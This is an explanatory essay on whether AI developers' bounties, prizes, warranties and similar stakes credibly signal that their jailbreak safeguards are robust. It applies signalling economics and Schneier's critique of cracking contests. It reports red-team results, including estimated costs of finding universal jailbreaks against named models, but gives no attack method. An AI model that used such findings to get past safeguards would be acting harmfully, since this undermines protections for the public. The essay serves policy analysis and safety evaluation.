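# Can staked money credibly signal that an AI system's safeguards are robust?

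## What it means to stake money on an AI system's safeguards

Safeguards are measures to stop an AI system from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. Developers of advanced AI systems filter a model's inputs and outputs, monitor it in use, and train it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a method of getting past these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on a single request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) sets the threshold for a universal jailbreak at more than three quarters of those requests.

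A developer that wants outsiders to trust its safeguards can stake a sum of money that it loses if someone defeats them. The idea borrows from guarantees on used cars and from the rewards that software companies pay people who find bugs. It addresses a problem that economists have studied for half a century, in which the seller knows how good the product is but the buyer does not.

### What outsiders cannot see

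A developer has its own test results and a record of the attacks that worked in-house. Customers, regulators and the public mostly have the developer's description. Until recently, according to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developers usually described their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor. That shows improvement, but a much-improved model can still be easy to break. Reports from outside researchers do little to close the gap. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe the system, the developers that reward jailbreak reports on weapons topics require a non-disclosure agreement and grade the reports themselves, against criteria that the researcher never sees. A developer also has a reason to grade low, because admitting to a universal jailbreak damages its reputation. (Gleave runs FAR.AI and has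 dealt with these channels from the outside.)

Insurers have the same problem. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that carriers cannot tell whether the risk controls their clients claim to have actually exist. Full disclosure is not an easy solution, because the information needed to reassure outsiders may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. For example, a developer that published exactly how its filters work would help people get past them.

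A credible signal matters because safeguards differ widely in strength. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. Yet all four developers could have announced that their systems were safe at no cost, so the announcement alone would not help an outsider tell the strong safeguards from the weak ones.

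Economic models of the problem reduce this spread to two types of system, robust ones whose safeguards rarely fail under serious attack and fragile ones whose safeguards often do. Even a robust system can be broken. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose safeguards had held, to help with cyberattacks.

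The economist George Akerlof showed how such ignorance affects a market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is a lemon, American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car, so it is too low for the owners of good cars. They keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of those for sale, and the price falls further. In Akerlof's numerical example, buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does, so both sides could gain from every sale, yet no cars sell. At any given price, only owners who value their cars at less than that price will sell. Those cars are worth, on average, half the price to their owners and therefore three quarters of the price to buyers, who won't pay it.

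If the lemons argument holds for AI, a developer who spends heavily on safeguards will struggle to earn the money back from customers who cannot tell strong safeguards from weak ones. The analogy is imperfect because the buyer of a lemon bears the harm personally, while much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on people who never bought anything. Even well-informed customers might therefore underpay for safeguards.

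Akerlof listed guarantees first among the institutions that counter the problem, because a guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. In *Cyber warranties*, a study of the guarantees that some vendors attach to security products, Woods and Moore explain that a warranty costs the vendor money only when the product fails, whereas certification costs the same up front whether or not the product works. The vendor of a better product therefore pays less for the same warranty.

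### Stakes and triggers

A stake is money that the developer forfeits if someone shows that the safeguards failed in a specified way. The trigger is the written condition for forfeiting it. The trigger deserves at least as much attention as the sum, because a developer can stake a large sum only on failures that it does not expect.

A reward shows how much a company has staked on a safeguard only if defeating that safeguard triggers payment, as OpenAI's programs illustrate. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings in November 2026. That figure bears on refusal training and filters only if a jailbreak counts as such a finding. A separate public program for safety problems, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), excludes jailbreaks. It does cover attacks in which hostile text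 hijacks one of the company's AI agents, provided that the attack works at least half the time. A third, private program covers universal jailbreaks in biology and pays $50,000 to any admitted participant who can defeat a predefined set of biosafety questions (OpenAI, 2026). The $50,000 is therefore the relevant figure for what OpenAI has staked on resisting jailbreaks.

### Five arrangements

Five kinds of arrangement put money behind an AI system's performance. They differ in whose money it is, and the developer has a stake in the strict sense in only some of them.

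| Arrangement | Who puts up the money | Who collects it | What triggers payment | Does the developer itself lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for breaking a system | The developer, or a contest organiser and its sponsors | The attacker who succeeds | A break that meets the contest rules, within a fixed period | Yes, if it funds the prize; otherwise only in reputation |
| Standing bounty | The developer | A researcher who reports a flaw | A report that the developer accepts as within scope | Yes, though it receives the report in return |
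| Warranty to customers | The developer, often with an insurer behind it | The customer | The product misses a promised level of performance | Yes, unless the insurer pays |
| Insurance | The insurer | The policyholder, or people with claims against it | A loss or legal claim that the policy covers | Only the premium and any share of the loss that the policy leaves with it |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The developer, or those it has harmed | A disaster defined in advance | Only the yearly payments to investors |

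Prizes and bounties overlap. OpenAI's biology program began as a time-limited contest on one model, and in July 2026 OpenAI made it open-ended and doubled the reward from $25,000. Who pays matters more than this distinction. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 for breaking models from several leading developers. Because one pot covers many companies' models, a company may pay nothing when someone breaks its model. In Freysa, a 2024 game in which players tried to talk an AI agent out of a pot of money, most of the pot came from the players' own fees.

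A developer that pays a bounty learns of a hole in its safeguards before a criminal exploits it, so part of the payment buys information. A developer with fragile safeguards therefore has good reason to offer a bounty even if nobody treats the offer as a signal of robustness.

Warranties pay the customer instead of the attacker. The insurance firm Armilla sells one for AI products. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance* page, the developer promises a business customer that its system will meet agreed measures of performance, and the warranty funds the remedy if it does not. Those measures could concern accuracy rather than resistance to jailbreaks. Large insurers and reinsurers, including Swiss Re, back the product, and Woods and Moore found that insurers also backed some of the security warranties they examined. When an insurer pays the claim, the developer loses little more than its fee,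 so the promise reflects the insurer's confidence at least as much as the developer's.

Insurance is a different product from a warranty, and Lloyd's *Armilla AI* lists Armilla's warranty and liability cover separately. A developer that buys insurance passes a potential loss to the insurer instead of taking one on. The purchase alone is weak evidence that the safeguards are robust, since owners of fragile systems have the most to gain from cover. The price can inform outsiders if the insurer examined the system closely before setting it.

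Catastrophe bonds for AI are still only a proposal. In the version set out in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a separate legal entity holds investors' money as collateral, and the developer pays the investors a yearly sum, which the article estimates at 10 to 14 percent of the collateral. If the defined disaster happens, the collateral goes towards the damage and the investors bear the loss. The yearly payment would rise or fall with an independent rating of the developer's safety practices, so weak safeguards would cost the developer money even in a year without a disaster. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), no such market has formed because there is no accepted, measurable trigger for a payout. An outage or the withdrawal of a model, for example, may not track insured losses. "Bond" also has an older meaning, a deposit that someone forfeits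 by breaking a promise, and a developer that posted one would be staking its own money more fully than by making yearly payments to investors.

### What posting reveals and what survival reveals

A developer's decision to stake money on its safeguards can give outsiders evidence that they are robust, since perhaps only a developer confident in its safeguards would do so. If people then try to claim the money and fail, that can also be evidence. These two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, but they rest on different assumptions.

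A used-car guarantee is an example of the first case, posting. Two dealers, one selling sound cars and the other selling lemons, are each deciding whether to guarantee their cars for six months. Suppose a repair costs $1,000, and one in twenty sound cars and one in two lemons break down in that time. The guarantee then costs the first dealer an average of $50 a car and the second $500. If buyers who take a guaranteed car to be sound will pay $300 extra for it, the first dealer gains by offering the guarantee and the second would lose money by doing the same. Only sound cars are therefore guaranteed, and buyers are right to trust the guarantees. Economists call this outcome separating.

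If the extra payment were $800, the dealer in lemons would also gain from offering a guarantee, so both dealers would offer one. If it were $30, neither would. In both cases buyers learn nothing from the dealers' choices, because the dealers act alike. This is called pooling. Fine print can also produce pooling. If the guarantee excludes the engine and gearbox, and those are the parts that fail in lemons, it costs the two dealers nearly the same and either can afford it.

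Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 economics prize with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, developed the general theory with education as the costly signal. Its central result, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), is that signalling can succeed only if its cost differs enough between senders. Success also depends on expectations. If employers assume that a diploma is unrelated to ability, they pay everyone the average wage, no applicant studies merely to impress them, and nothing corrects the assumption. Stakes on AI safeguards could stay rare for the same reason, if developers expect nobody to draw a conclusion from them.

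In the AI case, the $300 corresponds to whatever the developer gains when outsiders believe its system is robust, and the repair bill corresponds to the stake multiplied by the chance of losing it. The assumption that the dealer knows which cars are lemons fits AI developers less well. A developer may sincerely believe that its safeguards are robust because nobody has yet found the jailbreak that breaks them, and a stake can convey only what the developer knows.

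The evidence from an unclaimed stake depends on how hard people tried to break the safeguards, not on the developer's knowledge or honesty. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make a model guarded by Anthropic's new filters answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. The offer itself was almost no evidence of robustness, because Anthropic could easily afford to lose $15,000 and could have made the same offer for a fragile system. Any evidence the test produced came from the 3,000 hours of attempts. By contrast, if a developer posted a very large stake this morning and nobody has tried to claim it yet, the stake shows only that the developer is willing to risk the money.

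A developer's decision to post a stake and the stake's survival under attack are separate kinds of evidence that safeguards are robust. If a regulator required every developer to post a stake, posting would reveal nothing, but a stake that survived determined attack would still be some evidence of robustness. The same holds for a contest that a third party funds. Survival is evidence only if attackers actually tried, while posting is evidence only if the developer expected them to try when it put up the money. A developer risks nothing by posting a stake that everyone knows will go unchallenged.

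The first prominent proposal to bring bounties to AI safety relied on attackers' effort. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report written by people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to make developers' claims checkable. They thought outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, to seek out and report problems, so they recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that more scrutiny would make it more likely that someone confirmed or refuted a developer's claims. But they cautioned that some flaws are hard to discover even with a bounty, and that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to provide strong assurance.

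Few organizations adopted the bias half of the proposal. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) counted five programs, and only one of them, Twitter's in 2021, was run by a company on its own AI tool. The safety half was adopted more widely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes the commitments that AI companies made in 2023. The companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. A company could therefore keep its commitment by adding its AI products to an ordinary security bounty, without paying for jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programs at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model safety bounty is open by invitation only. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI,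 the maker of Grok, still excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they ran.

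## The view that stakes separate robust systems from fragile ones

On this view, a large enough stake works like a used-car guarantee that is worth offering only if the cars are sound. Only developers with robust systems post one, so outsiders can identify those systems without access to the models or any skill at breaking them. They need to know only the size of the stake, what would forfeit it, and roughly what the developer stands to gain from their trust. In its strongest form, the view also holds that a refusal to stake is evidence that the safeguards are fragile.

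Economists developed both ideas for ordinary markets. The first comes from Spence's work on signalling, and the second from Sanford Grossman's analysis of what buyers should conclude from a weak or missing warranty. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, and stakes on AI safeguards fit Spence's assumptions better than Grossman's.

### Why a signal must cost the weaker type more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell productive workers from unproductive ones. In his example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker is worth 2. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but productive workers find it easier, so a unit of education costs them 0.5 and costs unproductive workers 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else.

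Reaching the threshold therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. Unproductive workers won't reach a threshold above 1 unit, because the education would cost them more than the raise, but productive workers will reach any threshold below 2 units. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are worth more is correct. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

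A higher threshold within that range sorts workers no better, although productive workers spend far more to reach 1.9 units than 1.1. Spence also found that an education requirement can persist without sorting anyone. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the employer assumes that anyone below the threshold is unproductive. If the threshold is below half a unit, everyone gets enough education to avoid that label. Small AI bounties could likewise fail to separate robust systems from fragile ones if every developer offers one because not having one would look bad.

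With a warranty, the difference in cost comes from the product itself. *Warranties* (Wehrt 1998), a survey of the economic theory, compares a seller whose product is cheap to make but often fails with one whose product is more reliable but costs more to make. In the used-car example, suppose a sound car also costs its dealer $150 more to acquire. Without guarantees, the dealer in lemons can always charge less. But since one in twenty sound cars and one in two lemons break down, each dollar of guaranteed cover adds an average of 5 cents to the cost of selling a sound car and 50 cents to the cost of selling a lemon. At about $333 of cover, the two cars cost the same to sell, and above that the sound car is cheaper to sell.

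Economists call this condition single crossing because the two dealers' cost lines cross once when plotted against the amount of cover. With stakes, each additional dollar staked costs the developer of a fragile system more than the developer of a robust one, because the developer of the fragile system is more likely to lose it.

### What buyers should conclude from a weak warranty

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers who would deal with it only once. He assumed that the seller knows the product's quality, that anyone can verify afterwards whether the product failed, that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure, and that warranties cost nothing to write or enforce. He also assumed that buyers dislike risk and think carefully about the seller's motives.

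Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to its buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. The seller can charge $1,000 and promise a full refund if it breaks, since the buyer then cannot lose. If the seller instead offers the machine for $900 with no refund, the seller gives up $100 on every sale to avoid refunding $1,000 on some of them. The buyer can infer that more than one machine in ten breaks, because otherwise the seller would earn at least as much by offering the refund. A machine that breaks that often is worth less than $900, so the buyer refuses.

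The same reasoning applies to every other partial warranty, so every seller, good or bad, offers a full one. This is pooling, since buyers cannot tell from the warranty which machines are reliable, but they don't need to because the seller bears the whole loss. A seller whose machines break half the time keeps an average of $500 per sale, while one whose machines break one time in twenty keeps $950. Grossman contrasted this with Spence's later model, from 1977, in which many sellers compete and the better ones offer larger warranties.

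Grossman's argument is the best support for reading a missing stake as a bad sign. He made the same point about facts that a seller could prove at no cost. If a seller does not say how many apples are in a closed box, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. This reasoning requires no track record, unlike Spence's, in which an employer learns from successive groups of hires whether education predicts productivity. Outsiders judging AI safeguards have only a few leading developers to learn from.

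The argument is weaker for a stake on jailbreaks. It relies on the warranty paying the person who suffers the loss, whereas a jailbreak bounty pays the attacker, and anyone harmed by a later misuse of the system gets nothing. Pooling on a generous bounty would therefore not protect outsiders the way pooling on full refunds protects Grossman's buyers. Outsiders would remain exposed to the harm, so they still need stakes to separate robust systems from fragile ones.

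A developer with robust safeguards may also decline to post a stake because setting one up costs something, or because its customers already know the safeguards are robust. Kurlat and Scheuer's *Signaling to Experts* (2019) extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. Some highly productive workers then skip the signal, and better-informed employers hire them anyway. A developer that sells mainly to organizations with their own teams for attacking AI models might similarly see little reason to stake. A missing stake is more suspicious when customers cannot test the safeguards themselves.

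Grossman was surprised that sellers do not use warranties more. He noted that he could buy insurance against theft, but not from the company that sold him a burglar alarm. He thought it mattered that the seller provide the insurance, because its terms would then vary with the seller's quality.

### How large the stake must be

Unlike the used-car dealers in the earlier example, who offered a guarantee of fixed size, a developer can choose the size of its stake, so we must ask which sizes will separate robust systems from fragile ones.

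Let S be the stake. The claim probability, q, is the chance that the developer forfeits the stake during its term. The value of being believed, V, is what the developer gains if outsiders believe its system is robust rather than fragile. If posting the stake persuades them, the developer gains V and loses qS on average. A developer that cares only about its average return will post the stake if qS is at most V, so the largest stake it will post is V/q.

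A fragile system has a higher claim probability (q_F) than a robust one (q_R), so its developer reaches this limit sooner. Only robust developers post when the stake is above the fragile developer's limit and no higher than the robust developer's:

V/q_F < S ≤ V/q_R

Spence derived the same expression for education, with the cost of each unit of education in place of the claim probability.

Suppose being believed is worth $2 million, and a robust system has a 5% chance of losing the stake while a fragile one has a 50% chance. The developer of the fragile system would stake at most $2 million divided by 0.5, or $4 million, and the developer of the robust system at most $2 million divided by 0.05, or $40 million. Stakes above $4 million and up to $40 million therefore separate robust systems from fragile ones.

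With a $10 million stake, a robust developer expects to lose $500,000 and come out $1.5 million ahead. A fragile developer would expect to lose $5 million to gain $2 million, so it doesn't post the stake. With a $3 million stake, the fragile developer expects to lose only $1.5 million, so it posts too. With a $50 million stake, even the robust developer would expect to lose $2.5 million, more than the $2 million gain, so neither posts.

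If developers of both robust and fragile systems post stakes, outsiders will eventually notice that some staked systems are fragile, and they will reward stakes less. Developers may keep posting anyway, as with Spence's uninformative requirement. Suppose that half of all systems are robust, and that outsiders who see a stake give its owner a benefit worth $1 million, half of what they would give if they were certain the system was robust. The developer of a fragile system will still post a $1 million stake, which costs it $500,000 on average, if it would otherwise be the only developer without one.

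A robust developer has no reason to stake much more than $4 million. A stake just above that level excludes the fragile developer and costs the robust one about $200,000 on average. A $40 million stake would exclude the fragile developer no more reliably, and it would use up the robust developer's entire $2 million gain. Larger stakes can convey more when there are more than two types of developer. For example, the limit for a developer whose system has a 10% claim probability is $20 million, so a robust developer can also distinguish itself from that developer by posting $25 million.

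Stakes could also lead developers to strengthen their safeguards. If the usual stake is $10 million, a developer that makes its fragile system robust can post the stake and gain $1.5 million on average, so any repair that costs less than that is worth making. Wehrt describes this incentive as a separate function of warranties, since a seller who must pay for failures has a reason to prevent them.

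By these standards, OpenAI's $50,000 reward for breaking its biology safeguards is small. Even if a fragile system cost the company ten such rewards a year, or $500,000, the offer would deter a developer with a fragile system only if being believed for a year were worth less than that. The decision to offer the reward is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards.

### Costs that both types share

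A promise to pay is less convincing than money the developer has already handed over. The developer can put the stake in escrow with a third party, but then cannot use the money for anything else. If locking up the stake costs 10% of its value over the term, whether the system is robust or fragile, the cost of posting it rises from qS to (q + 0.1)S.

The fragile developer's limit is now $2 million divided by 0.6, or about $3.3 million. The robust developer's limit is $2 million divided by 0.15, or about $13.3 million. The bottom of the range has fallen by a sixth and the top by two thirds. The shared cost lowers the robust developer's limit more because that developer had so little to pay before. At a stake of $10 million, it now pays $1 million to lock up the money and expects to forfeit $500,000. A fragile developer would pay the same $1 million, so two thirds of the robust developer's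 cost does nothing to distinguish the two.

The range is sensitive to the other assumptions as well:

| Case | Value of being believed | Claim probability, robust | Claim probability, fragile | Cost of capital | Stakes that separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2m | 5% | 50% | None | $4m to $40m |
| Capital is costly | $2m | 5% | 50% | 10% | $3.3m to $13.3m |
| Similar claim probabilities | $2m | 40% | 50% | None | $4m to $5m |
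| Being believed is worth far more | $1bn | 5% | 50% | None | $2bn to $20bn |
| One success in ten leads to a claim | $2m | 0.5% | 5% | None | $40m to $400m |
| One success in ten leads to a claim, and capital is costly | $2m | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | $13.3m to $19m |

### What breaks the result

Separation depends above all on the difference between the two claim probabilities. Without a cost of capital, the largest stake that works divided by the smallest equals q_F divided by q_R, whatever the value of being believed. When the probabilities are 40% and 50%, only stakes between $4 million and $5 million work, and nobody knows V precisely enough to set a stake reliably within that range. The probabilities can be close even when one system is much stronger than the other. Both will be close to zero if few capable attackers try, if the trigger excludes the likely failures, or if nobody can establish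 that a failure occurred.

Even a uniformly low rate of claims causes problems. The usual models assume that every buyer with a faulty product makes a claim, but Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, written at the US Federal Trade Commission, studied a market in which half of them never do. A firm that sold only to these customers would never pay for a failure, so it would have no reason to make its product reliable. These customers would do better to buy what the claimers buy, even though they would pay for a warranty they never use, because the claimers give the seller a reason to maintain quality. Golding found that many combinations of warranty and quality could persist in such a market, some better for one group and some for the other, and that firms have no incentive to make claiming as easy as possible.

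With AI, the people who fail to claim may be attackers who would rather use or sell a jailbreak than report it. If only one successful attack in ten leads to a claim, both claim probabilities fall by a factor of ten. The ratio between them is unchanged, so separation remains possible in principle, but without capital costs, deterring the fragile developer now takes a stake of more than $40 million. With capital costs, the range of stakes that separate the two developers shrinks to between $13.3 million and $19 million, because the capital cost they both bear outweighs the small difference in their expected forfeits.

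When being believed is worth a great deal to developers, the whole range of stakes that separate robust systems from fragile ones moves upwards. If outsiders' trust would win a developer $1 billion in business, a fragile developer would risk any stake up to $2 billion. The signal is therefore hardest to establish where a false reputation for robustness is most profitable.

A different problem arises when being believed is worth little, because developers then gain little from making their systems robust. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models AI services whose quality many users cannot check even after using them. Two firms each choose between a cheap, fast model and a more reliable one that costs more and responds more slowly. A firm with a reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. Under some conditions both firms offer the low-quality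 model, even though users and firms together would be better off if one firm offered the reliable model. The paper concerns certificates, but customers could just as easily misunderstand a stake's trigger. If so few understood the trigger that being believed was worth only $200,000, stakes between $400,000 and $4 million would still separate existing robust systems from fragile ones. But the developer of a robust system would gain at most about $180,000 from posting a stake, which would not pay for much work on safeguards.

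The signal also depends on developers knowing whether their own systems are robust. A developer that wrongly believes its fragile system has a 5% claim probability will post $10 million as readily as the developer of a robust system. Such mistakes weaken the signal but don't necessarily make it useless. Suppose that half of all systems are robust and that one in five developers of fragile systems makes this mistake. For every 50 robust systems with a stake there will be 10 fragile ones, so an outsider who sees a stake can raise their estimate of the chance that the system is robust from 50% to 83%.

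These mistakes are probably more common with AI than with household goods. Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect some items, from design flaws, which affect all of them. A manufacturer can estimate its rate of manufacturing flaws from past production. It offers a warranty on a badly designed product only if it does not know about the flaw. Wehrt suggests this may be why the warranty literature concentrates on manufacturing flaws. A universal jailbreak resembles a design flaw because it works on every copy of the model. The developer cannot count past failures of a model it has just trained, so its estimate of q depends on how well its own testers imitate future attackers.

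The calculation also holds only if the developer can pay. If a small company with $3 million in assets promises $10 million, it can lose only the $3 million. With a fragile system, its expected loss is $1.5 million instead of $5 million, so it will make the promise to gain $2 million. Wehrt notes a similar problem with warranties, which cannot bind a firm that has dissolved before the defects appear. Escrow solves this problem but locks up capital.

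### Why good sellers sometimes offer less cover

In some models, the best products do not carry the most generous warranties, even if warranties cost better sellers less, because a warranty also affects how buyers treat the product. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, studied goods whose performance depends on both the seller and the buyer. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, and here both sides are subject to it.

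Wehrt gives the example of a car engine, which must be built well and driven responsibly. Under a full warranty, the manufacturer has a financial reason to build the engine well, but the driver has none to look after it. Without a warranty, the driver takes care, but the manufacturer can skimp on quality. Neither can observe the other's effort, so no level of coverage gives both the right incentive. They normally settle on a warranty that covers part of the loss, so a limited warranty need not mean that the seller doubts the product. Coricelli and Luini, in *Double Moral Hazard*, a review and laboratory study, report that Cooper and Ross found no explicit link between a product's quality and its warranty.

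Lutz (1989), in *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard*, showed that the usual pattern can reverse. When buyers choose how well to maintain a product, a seller can signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price. An outsider who knew only the size of the warranty would then wrongly infer low quality.

According to *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties* (Tan, 1988), a larger warranty encourages the seller to improve the product and the buyer to neglect it. Products with larger warranties follow the usual pattern of failing less often if the seller's work matters more to reliability, but fail more often if the buyer's care matters more. In the second case, the buyers who most need the product to work look after it so well that a warranty is worth little to them, so they choose a version with a smaller one.

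When a developer runs its model on its own servers, it controls the training, filters and monitoring, and an ordinary customer has almost no influence on whether a jailbreak works. Customer carelessness is therefore a poor reason to limit the stake. By Tan's test, more robust systems should carry larger stakes in this case, as the simple theory predicts.

Customers have more influence when a business builds the model into its own product. The business may connect an AI agent to its email and payment systems, decide what the agent can do without approval, or switch off some of the filters. A developer that guaranteed the result in full would be paying for losses caused by other people's decisions, so it could reasonably exclude failures that arise from the customer's settings, or cover only part of the loss. The case for such limits is stronger for models that customers download and modify,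 because the developer no longer controls the safeguards at all.

A jailbreak stake changes attackers' behaviour most. Tan remarks that full cover might lead some consumers to break a product on purpose. With a washing machine this would be fraud, but a developer that offers a prize for jailbreaks is asking people to break its system. A larger prize will probably attract more effort and raise the claim probability of both robust and fragile systems. The developer has to allow for this when it chooses the stake, but it cannot cite careless customers as a reason to exclude jailbreaks. The cost of capital, or doubts about its own estimate of q, would more plausibly explain the exclusion.

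### What a warranty's price reveals

Most of these models are about which sellers will offer a warranty. In *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products*, Woods and Simpson (2018) instead asked what a customer could infer from the terms of a security product's warranty.

In the model, an attack causes a fixed loss. Each vendor chooses how much to invest in its product, what price to charge, and what share of the loss to cover. Investment lowers the chance of a successful attack, but with diminishing returns and never to zero. Customers know the price, the share covered and the size of the loss, but they cannot see the investment. Without warranties, the result is a market for lemons in which vendors invest nothing.

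Woods and Simpson derive four inferences from warranties. The following example uses some of their illustrative values, treated as thousands of dollars. Suppose an attack costs the customer $500,000 and hits an unprotected customer 90% of the time, and a vendor charges $50,000 for its product and covers half the loss.

The price puts a ceiling on the customer's expected loss, meaning the loss from an attack multiplied by its probability. A vendor that has already paid for development may sell at a price that doesn't recover those costs, but it will not sell for less than the average warranty payout. That payout is half the expected loss. So half the expected loss is at most 50, and the whole of it is at most 100, which implies a chance of attack of no more than 20%. In general, the expected loss cannot exceed the price divided by the share of the loss covered. (The paper's summary calls this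 a lower bound, but the derivation gives an upper one.)

The customer can make this inference without knowing how the product works, but must know what share of the loss the warranty covers. The inference also requires that the vendor know its own failure rate and not sell warranties at a loss to attract customers. The ceiling can be far above the true figure, because the price also has to cover development costs and profit.

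The customer can also estimate the minimum the vendor must have invested. In the example, reducing the chance of attack from 90% to 20% takes an investment of at least 3.9. But to calculate this, the customer must know how the chance of attack falls as spending rises and how efficiently this vendor spends, and few customers would know either.

A third inference gives the vendor's actual investment instead of a minimum, provided that the vendor committed to the warranty first and then chose the most profitable level of investment. Such a vendor keeps investing until another dollar saves only a dollar in payouts. If the warranty covers half the loss, the vendor invests about 14.7, and the chance of attack falls to about 6%. If it covers the full loss, the vendor invests about 21, and the chance falls to 4.5%. The customer needs the same technical knowledge as before, and must also believe that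 the vendor chose its investment in response to the warranty.

Woods and Simpson regard their last inference as perhaps the most powerful. The customer estimates the expected loss by asking how much more the vendor would charge for a larger warranty. Covering another tenth of the loss costs the vendor a tenth of the expected loss, so if the price rises by 3.2, the expected loss is 32. The customer needs only two prices for the same product and no technical knowledge. However, the inference assumes that the vendor is indifferent to risk. A cautious vendor will charge extra for taking on more liability, and the customer will then overestimate the expected loss.

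Woods and Simpson acknowledge that real contracts would weaken all four inferences. A contract lists the events it covers instead of promising a percentage, so customers must work out how much of their risk those events represent. Insurers avoid covering losses that are hard to value, such as damaged reputation and stolen intellectual property, and vendors are no better placed to cover them. Prices must also allow for careless customers and for the chance that the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. One event can hit many customers at once, and a vendor may become insolvent before it has paid all their claims. A universal jailbreak could have this effect on a developer that had guaranteed one model to thousands of businesses.

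A stake implies a ceiling similar to the one on expected loss. Ignoring capital costs, a developer posts a stake S only if qS is at most V, where q is its claim probability and V is the value of being believed. Posting therefore shows that the developer believes q is at most V/S. If being believed is worth $2 million and the stake is $10 million, the developer must put its chance of losing the stake at 20% or less. If locking up the money costs 10% of the stake, the ceiling drops to 10%. But an outsider can only guess at V. If being believed were worth $8 million, a developer with no capital costs would post the same stake even if it put its chance of losing at 80%.

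A large customer, such as a government department, could avoid guessing by asking for two prices, one with a $10 million stake and one with a $20 million stake. A developer with a robust system and no capital costs would need to charge $500,000 more for the larger stake. One with a fragile system would need to charge $5 million more. The developer of the fragile system could quote $500,000 anyway to win the contract, but it would lose an average of $4.5 million on the extra stake, so bluffing would make sense only if the contract was worth more than that.

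## The view that an unclaimed prize proves little

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argued that a product that has survived a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest. He was criticising encryption companies, which offered money to anyone who could break their products, long before AI developers did the same, and treated an unclaimed prize as a sign of strength. A reader can accept much of both his argument and the signalling models, because his argument is about survival under attack and the models are about the decision to post a stake.

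### Schneier's case against contests

Schneier's first complaint was that contest rules are usually unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key. They also count partial results, since a method too slow to use in practice can still show that a cipher is weaker than its designers promised. Most contests neither give attackers that knowledge nor count partial results. One company, Jaws Technologies, offered a prize for decrypting a file but did not explain how its algorithm worked. Schneier found reconstructing a hidden algorithm tedious, and few academics will bother, so its flaws can go unnoticed for years. He listed six systems, including the cipher on DVDs, that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked. Some had been in wide use for years.

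Nobody controls the analysis, either. If ten people spend 100 hours each on a contest, the sponsor cannot claim 1,000 hours of testing, because all ten may have tried the same attacks. They may also have been amateurs trying their luck.

Schneier also argued that most prizes were too small to pay for a thorough analysis. He valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work, which he thought too short even to dig through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for 20 weeks, which he still considered too little for a thorough job. A million dollars pays for about four years, and he wrote that this "starts to become interesting", but most companies at the time could not afford it.

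Even these figures overstate the prizes' value, because they assume that the cryptanalyst is certain to win. The cryptanalyst may find nothing, a rival may win first, or the company may refuse to pay. Someone with a one in ten chance of winning $100,000 should value the prize at $10,000, which again pays for two weeks' work. The cryptanalyst could instead earn a fee for the analysis, or publish a paper about a system that people actually use.

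Schneier compared the contests to offering $10,000 to the first person who broke into his home and stole a book. If nobody claimed the money, perhaps no capable burglar had heard of the offer, or the capable ones were busy. A burglar might have found it easier to forge the deed to the house. Another might have got in and decided to come back when there was something worth more than $10,000 to steal.

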